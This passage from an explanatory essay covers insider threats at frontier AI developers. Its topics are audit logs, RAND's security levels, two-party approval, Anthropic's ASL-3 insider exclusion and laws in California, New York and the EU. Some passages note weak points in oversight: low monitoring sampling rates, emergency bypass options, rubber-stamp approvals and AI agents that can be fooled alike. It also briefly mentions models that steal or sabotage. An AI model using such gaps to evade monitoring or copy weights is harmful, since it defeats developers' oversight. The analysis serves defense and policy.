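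Comprehensive logs can also help whistleblowers. Suppose a researcher warns in March that a model has failed a safety test, and in June her company says nobody knew. If the company's administrators can't alter the records, an investigator with legal authority can still find her dated warning, which might otherwise have disappeared. This works only if the logs also cover the company's leaders. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry eventually restrict even chief executives from bypassing their companies' rules on using internal models, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

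### The log as a target

A central archive of all critical work would be among a developer's most valuable assets. The questions researchers ask their models reveal what they are working on, and training records show how the models are made. A log of tests on a helpful-only model may include its dangerous answers, and a foreign intelligence service could use the access records to identify which engineers are worth approaching. Storing all this in one place could let a thief find it without searching many separate projects.

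A developer can make the log archive less valuable to attackers by storing less in it. Most investigations need only a file's fingerprint and version number in the log, so the file itself can stay in its own restricted project. Full answers from dangerous tests can go into a separate encrypted store, with a key that two people must use together. Analysts can use an interface that returns search results but prevents bulk copying, a protection developers also use for model weights. The few people who maintain the archive need the strictest vetting in the company, because they could learn more from it than almost any researcher knows.

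Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their insider defenses to regulators in a confidential annex, because malicious staff could use a public description as a guide. Anthropic likewise left the simplest ways of disabling its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is a sound reason, but outsiders can't check how serious the gaps are. The company does publish its sampling rates, so a careful insider can tell roughly where monitoring is lightest. Raising the 0.2 percent rate would remove most of that advantage, and Anthropic could then publish the figure with little risk.

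## What RAND, Anthropic and the law ask of developers

Anthropic wrote its own logging goal and will grade its own progress. Outsiders comparing developers mostly use the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND defined in its 2024 report on model weights. Some companies' safety policies now refer to these levels too.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attackers a system should be able to stop, and lists the minimum measures it considers necessary to stop them. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. The lists come largely from interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialized in insider threats.

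| Level | Attackers to stop | Access to the weights | Vetting | Monitoring | Approval by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | None listed | Log of which account opened the weights, and when | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The whole development team, with hardware keys | None listed | Uneditable record of every sensitive action | None listed |
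| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | Background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Automatic alarms, and manual review of a sample | Two people for changes to sensitive code, several for a copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | No outside companies | A reliability program like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | An alarm for any action that fits no known pattern | A 24-hour wait before code changes take effect |
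| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody alone with the system | Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | Frequent physical inspection of every device | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |

RAND's ban on shared accounts applies from SL1, the lowest security level, where every user gets a device and an account that nobody else uses. If Security Boulevard was right that the Mythos group exploited contractors' shared accounts, the contractor was breaking a rule that RAND considers necessary against hobbyists.

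Vetting begins only at SL3. RAND does not count insiders among the threats that SL2 should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 without checking anyone's background.

The three limits at SL3 apply to different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, on a server that restricts how much data can leave it. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring storage devices in or out. Up to 20 may copy the weights. Everyone else uses the model through an interface that returns only answers. People with any of the three kinds of access must renew their permissions periodically.

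RAND suggests that a researcher on the restricted server might receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, a thief would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers conspiring would need 20 months. But RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in less detail or take only part of the model, so a developer should assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data. At a tenth, the 50 conspirators would need two months, and a single thief a little over eight years.

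RAND's examples are not quite consistent. RAND also suggests keeping the server's total yearly output below 1 percent of the weights' size, but 50 researchers with quotas of a gigabyte a month each could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. A developer would have to set much smaller quotas or a much looser total limit.

The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed even more about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The lists of measures for SL1 and SL2 are therefore much more reliable than those for SL4 and SL5.

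### Two-party authorization

From SL3 upward, RAND relies heavily on two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Suppose an engineer has to copy an unreleased model's weights to a new data center. She can't copy them herself and has to file a request that names the model, the destination, the number of copies and a deadline.

The system picks an approver from outside her team, Samuel Osei, the invented reviewer who approved Joan Petrie's change to a safety test, and sends him the request. Osei logs in with his own hardware key. Before approving, he reads the exact command the system will run, not just Fischer's description of it, and phones the data center to confirm that staff there expect a copy. Because this is a full copy of the weights, RAND would also want approval from a senior executive, such as the head of security.

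The system attaches each approval to a fingerprint of the request, so if Fischer later changes the destination, the approvals no longer count. It makes the one copy itself, logs all three names and cancels the permission, so none of the three can copy the weights alone at any point.

RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval for security code, for instance by using an emergency option to force a change through or by editing the files directly instead of using the standard tools. Engineers like such options because they save time when something breaks. A developer that keeps one should treat it like an emergency account and have the system send an alert whenever anyone uses it.

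Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose 20 people can request and approve copies, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that the group contains at least one thief is about 2 percent, and the chance of at least two is about 0.02 percent, so requiring a second approval appears to reduce the risk a hundredfold.

That calculation assumes that people turn to theft independently, but a thief may persuade a friend, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited Fischer will ask her who approves her requests. If a thief has even a 10 percent chance of winning over a colleague, the risk is 0.2 percent, ten times the earlier figure. Choosing approvers at random helps, because if Fischer has one accomplice among 19 possible approvers, she has about a 5 percent chance of being assigned that person. She could withdraw the request and try again, so the company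 should investigate anyone who repeatedly cancels requests.

The accomplice may not know about the theft. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a purpose that suits the employee's beliefs. Fischer could do the same to Osei. An intruder who controlled both their laptops could file a request and approve it overnight without either of them. The 24-hour wait at SL4 is meant for that case. It gives other people time to see a proposed change and block it, though it also delays legitimate repairs by a day.

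Routine approval is probably a more common weakness than collusion. If Osei receives 60 requests a day, nearly all of them honest, he will soon approve most of them after a glance. If he reads one request in ten carefully and recognizes half of the bad ones he reads, he has a 5 percent chance of stopping a theft. When he misses one, the log will still show two names, as though the control had worked.

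A developer can reduce the load by requiring a second approval only for actions that could do serious harm. It can also measure how carefully approvers read requests. RAND recommends sending staff fake phishing emails, and a company could likewise send Osei an occasional request with a wrong destination. If he approved six of 20 such requests in a year, the company would know it had a problem and roughly how large it was.

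AI agents could weaken the rule further. If Fischer's agent writes the request and Osei's agent recommends approving it, both agents may run on the same model, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the other.

### Levels for research findings

Caps on access and second approvals work for weights because a company can keep the weights in a few places and control every copy. Research findings are harder to contain because an engineer can remember them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate scale for findings, again with five levels for the same five classes of attacker.

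They identified 44 ways in which findings can leak. The experts they consulted considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest, to use human methods or exploit carelessness by the developer's staff. Almost anyone can listen to a conference talk in which a researcher reveals slightly too much, while breaking into a well-defended data center takes great skill.

A developer cannot put all its findings behind one interface, so the main defense is to divide them up. From the second level onward, compartments become steadily stricter, so fewer people know a complete method and fewer computers hold it. The first two levels are otherwise close to ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a program to detect malicious insiders, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could adopt and still resemble an ordinary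 company.

The fourth and fifth levels would change researchers' lives much more. They include vetting to government standards, isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Applying strict protection to findings as well as weights affects almost everyone who does research, not only the few people who handle weights.

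A developer can protect its weights and its findings at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its findings at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Protecting the findings more strongly than the weights would make less sense, since a thief can work out some of a developer's methods by studying a stolen model. They decline to say which findings deserve which level. A company can use their scale to see what it would have to do to keep a training recipe from a foreign state, but not to decide whether the recipe is worth that effort.

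### Where developers stand

RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it does not certify anyone. Published claims about a developer's security level are therefore judgments made by the developer or by outsiders.

Assessments of developers' security have become more favorable. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3. A blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. It called xAI's claim that a motivated non-state thief could not steal its critical model information "very implausible". After the Mythos incident in the spring of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by a co-author of the Delaney et al. report, put the leading developers at broadly SL3.

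Part of this improvement may be real, but none of these sources describes testing a company's systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with some measures close to SL4. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network. RAND recommends enforcing that limit in hardware, but Anthropic enforces it through the network. The same article says Anthropic's mistakes that spring showed a low baseline of security, which is hard to reconcile with SL3.

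RAND warns that extra protection in one area does not make up for a gap in another. At SL3, any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. The reported access to Mythos through a contractor is a reason to doubt that Anthropic met that requirement, even if its network limits were good.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and arguably two, the Mistral and LLaMA cases. Both can be true if theft excludes leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately. But a company worried about insiders should count those leaks, and a carefully executed theft would leave no public evidence.

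Companies' own claims can also mean less than they seem to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Google DeepMind's framework, which promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. According to a footnote in the framework, this means alignment with RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. The company could therefore claim SL3 without, for example, screening anyone every six months. That isn't necessarily wrong, since RAND expects developers to adapt its lists of measures, but outsiders have nothing specific to check.

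The framework recommends SL2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research. For a model that could automate that research, it recommends SL4, but only as a measure for the whole field to adopt. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers SL3 appropriate for the models of its time, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. It argues that real assurance of safety would take SL5, but, like the framework, it doesn't want a careful company to adopt the higher level alone, since less careful rivals could then overtake it. This argument against acting alone is reasonable for the most demanding measures, but it is a poor reason to skip easy ones, such as removing old permissions.

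In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed over several months with AI developers and government partners, attempts to turn that level into detailed requirements. Some of these requirements approximate government capabilities in areas where private companies' methods may not be good enough. Engineers can build toward the standard, but no developer has shown that it meets the requirements.

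An audit would resolve more uncertainty than another estimate would. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important priority in AI security. Some of the paper's coauthors have a financial interest in such audits, including Dan Lahav, who also helped write RAND's 2024 report, but the gap in auditing exists regardless.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

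In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third of its own AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Under the security part of ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong protection of the model's weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. It did not promise to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources.

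Anthropic said at the time that access to the weights required two-party authorization. In its policy, it also promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders and state-compromised insiders. It had made this exclusion explicit in a policy update on 14 May, about a week before announcing that Opus 4 was under the standard.

Anthropic defined "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has such access or can request it for a limited time. Petrie, who only questions models, is therefore a basic insider, while Fischer is a sophisticated insider, even if she is unskilled at theft. The standard thus covered employees who would have to break into the systems that process the weights, but not those who had access or could request it.

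The exclusion was still in force in 2026. In its February Risk Report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic says that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take "sophisticated insiders" to mean people such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, but the policy's definition covers far more of the staff.

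ASL-3 requires less on this point than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders and applies its strictest measures to people who can access the weights. Anthropic may well apply some of those measures anyway, but it does not promise that they will work. That matters when reading an estimate that puts the company at "broadly SL3". Anthropic deserves credit for stating the limit openly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public security commitments.

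### The dispute over cloud companies

While the 2025 version of the policy was in force, critics argued that Anthropic was not keeping even this narrower promise. Claude runs in data centers owned by large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google. With an executive's support, an espionage team at one of those companies could get nearly unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critics saw no reason to exclude the teams with the best access and the most to gain.

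An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did exclude them. On this reading, an insider is anyone with authorized access to the systems, regardless of employer, so cloud company staff with access to machines that process the weights are sophisticated insiders. The employee cited a US government definition of insider threats to support this reading. The employee also argued that defending against any authorized person is similarly difficult, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. The employee was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough for models of that capability.

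The critics answered that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read the policy that way. One of them estimated that readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, while the employee's reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. The employee accepted that the reading might be unusual and offered to push for clearer wording.

The critics' interpretation fits the text better. The policy listed "internal employees" among the groups to defend against and dealt with partners' data centers separately, requiring Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data center would meet the standard. This is narrower than common usage in security work, where contractors and partners often count as insiders. The employee's reading would also exclude anyone given access from the promise, so Anthropic could make the promise easier to keep by giving access to more people.

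The practical danger is harder to judge. Stealing a customer's model would be a serious crime, and a cloud company that was caught would lose far more than it could gain from one model. One critic guessed that there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the big three cloud companies would attempt it within a year, and thought Anthropic's promises had always been unrealistically ambitious. The dispute still exposed a problem with voluntary rules, because Anthropic had written the rule and only Anthropic could decide what it meant.

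### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest of them must write a safety framework, publish it with any necessary redactions, and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or copying, including by its own people, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text.

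Neither law sets a minimum. Suppose one developer writes that it vets staff "as appropriate", and another writes that every six months it screens everyone who can copy weights. Both have described their approach. If neither then screens anyone for a year, the second has clearly broken its framework, but the first can argue that no screening was appropriate. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the first wording. The Anthropic employee in the dispute over cloud companies similarly concluded that so much specific detail in a policy was probably a bad idea.

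The laws do let a regulator enforce what a company has promised. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. That is little for such a company, though the publicity might cost it more. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. But the law defines unauthorized access to weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. If Fischer stole a model but had not yet used it, that clause would not require her employer to tell the state.

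Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The security measures in Appendix 4 include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and restrictions on sharing accounts and devices.

A signatory to the EU code may replace a measure listed in its appendix with another that achieves the same objective. A developer that checks nobody's background therefore still has to show that another measure achieves what those checks would. Unlike RAND, the code sets no numerical limits, so a company could let 300 people copy its weights if it had checked them all.

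The American laws therefore require a company to keep its own promises, while the EU code requires it to achieve an objective, which gives it less reason to be vague. But the code binds only companies that sign it. Others have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Signatories describe their security measures to the European AI Office, so the public may learn less about those measures than about a framework published in California.

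### Means, motive and opportunity

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but let them decide most of what to include. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, Delaney and colleagues propose a common template that would also suit the EU code. A developer would write two "safety cases", which are structured arguments, with evidence, that its use of a model is acceptably safe. One would address AI models that misbehave and the other malicious staff, and each would cover means, motive and opportunity.

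A staff member's means are their own skills plus whatever the model adds. Evidence about means includes trials of how much the model helps with weapons compared with public models, and tests of whether it refuses harmful requests from authorized employees. Evidence about motive includes background checks for high-risk jobs, violations of security rules, and the number of people the company has flagged. For opportunity, the evidence includes how many people hold each kind of access, how many can use helpful-only models, whether the company logs every interaction, and which actions need a second person's approval.

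Suppose Petrie's employer reports in January that 900 people can question its best internal model, 60 can train it further, 25 can use the helpful-only version and 12 can copy the weights. In February the company opens a new data center, and the number who can copy the weights rises to 45. The model and the staff haven't changed, but more people could now steal the weights. Under the template, the company would have to update its argument within 14 days rather than wait for the next quarterly report. A regulator who knew RAND's limit of 20 might ask why 45 people need that access.

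The three kinds of evidence differ in quality. Arguments about means will probably stop being valid as models improve. Evidence about motive is ambiguous, because a company that has flagged nobody may have honest staff or a poor detector. Opportunity is the easiest to test, because a company can give outside experts an ordinary employee's login and have them try to steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues also want tests in which the insider has help from a foreign intelligence service, which is the case Anthropic says it can't yet defend against.

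Developers who follow the template include the best arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. Without that explanation, a regulator could not tell whether a company skipped a test because the test was irrelevant or because the company expected to fail it. These rules are useful, but they depend on companies being honest about their weaknesses, which is more likely in a confidential document.

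That is another reason for the confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues recommend for the section on malicious staff. Their main reason is to avoid giving a thief a guide, which is also why companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired experts try to break in.

The argument is convincing for details such as alarm thresholds but weaker for general measures, since RAND has already published long lists of them. The dangerous information is which measures a particular company lacks. A collection of such annexes would also be a valuable target, because one regulator's office would hold records of every major developer's weak points.

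Secrecy also means that only the regulator can check the reports. Delaney and colleagues concede that reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them, and a small state office may have nobody who has run security at an AI company. A developer could publish a few facts without giving much away, such as how many people can copy its weights and whether outsiders have tested its defenses in the past year. A foreign agency that learned the number of people with access would still have to identify them.
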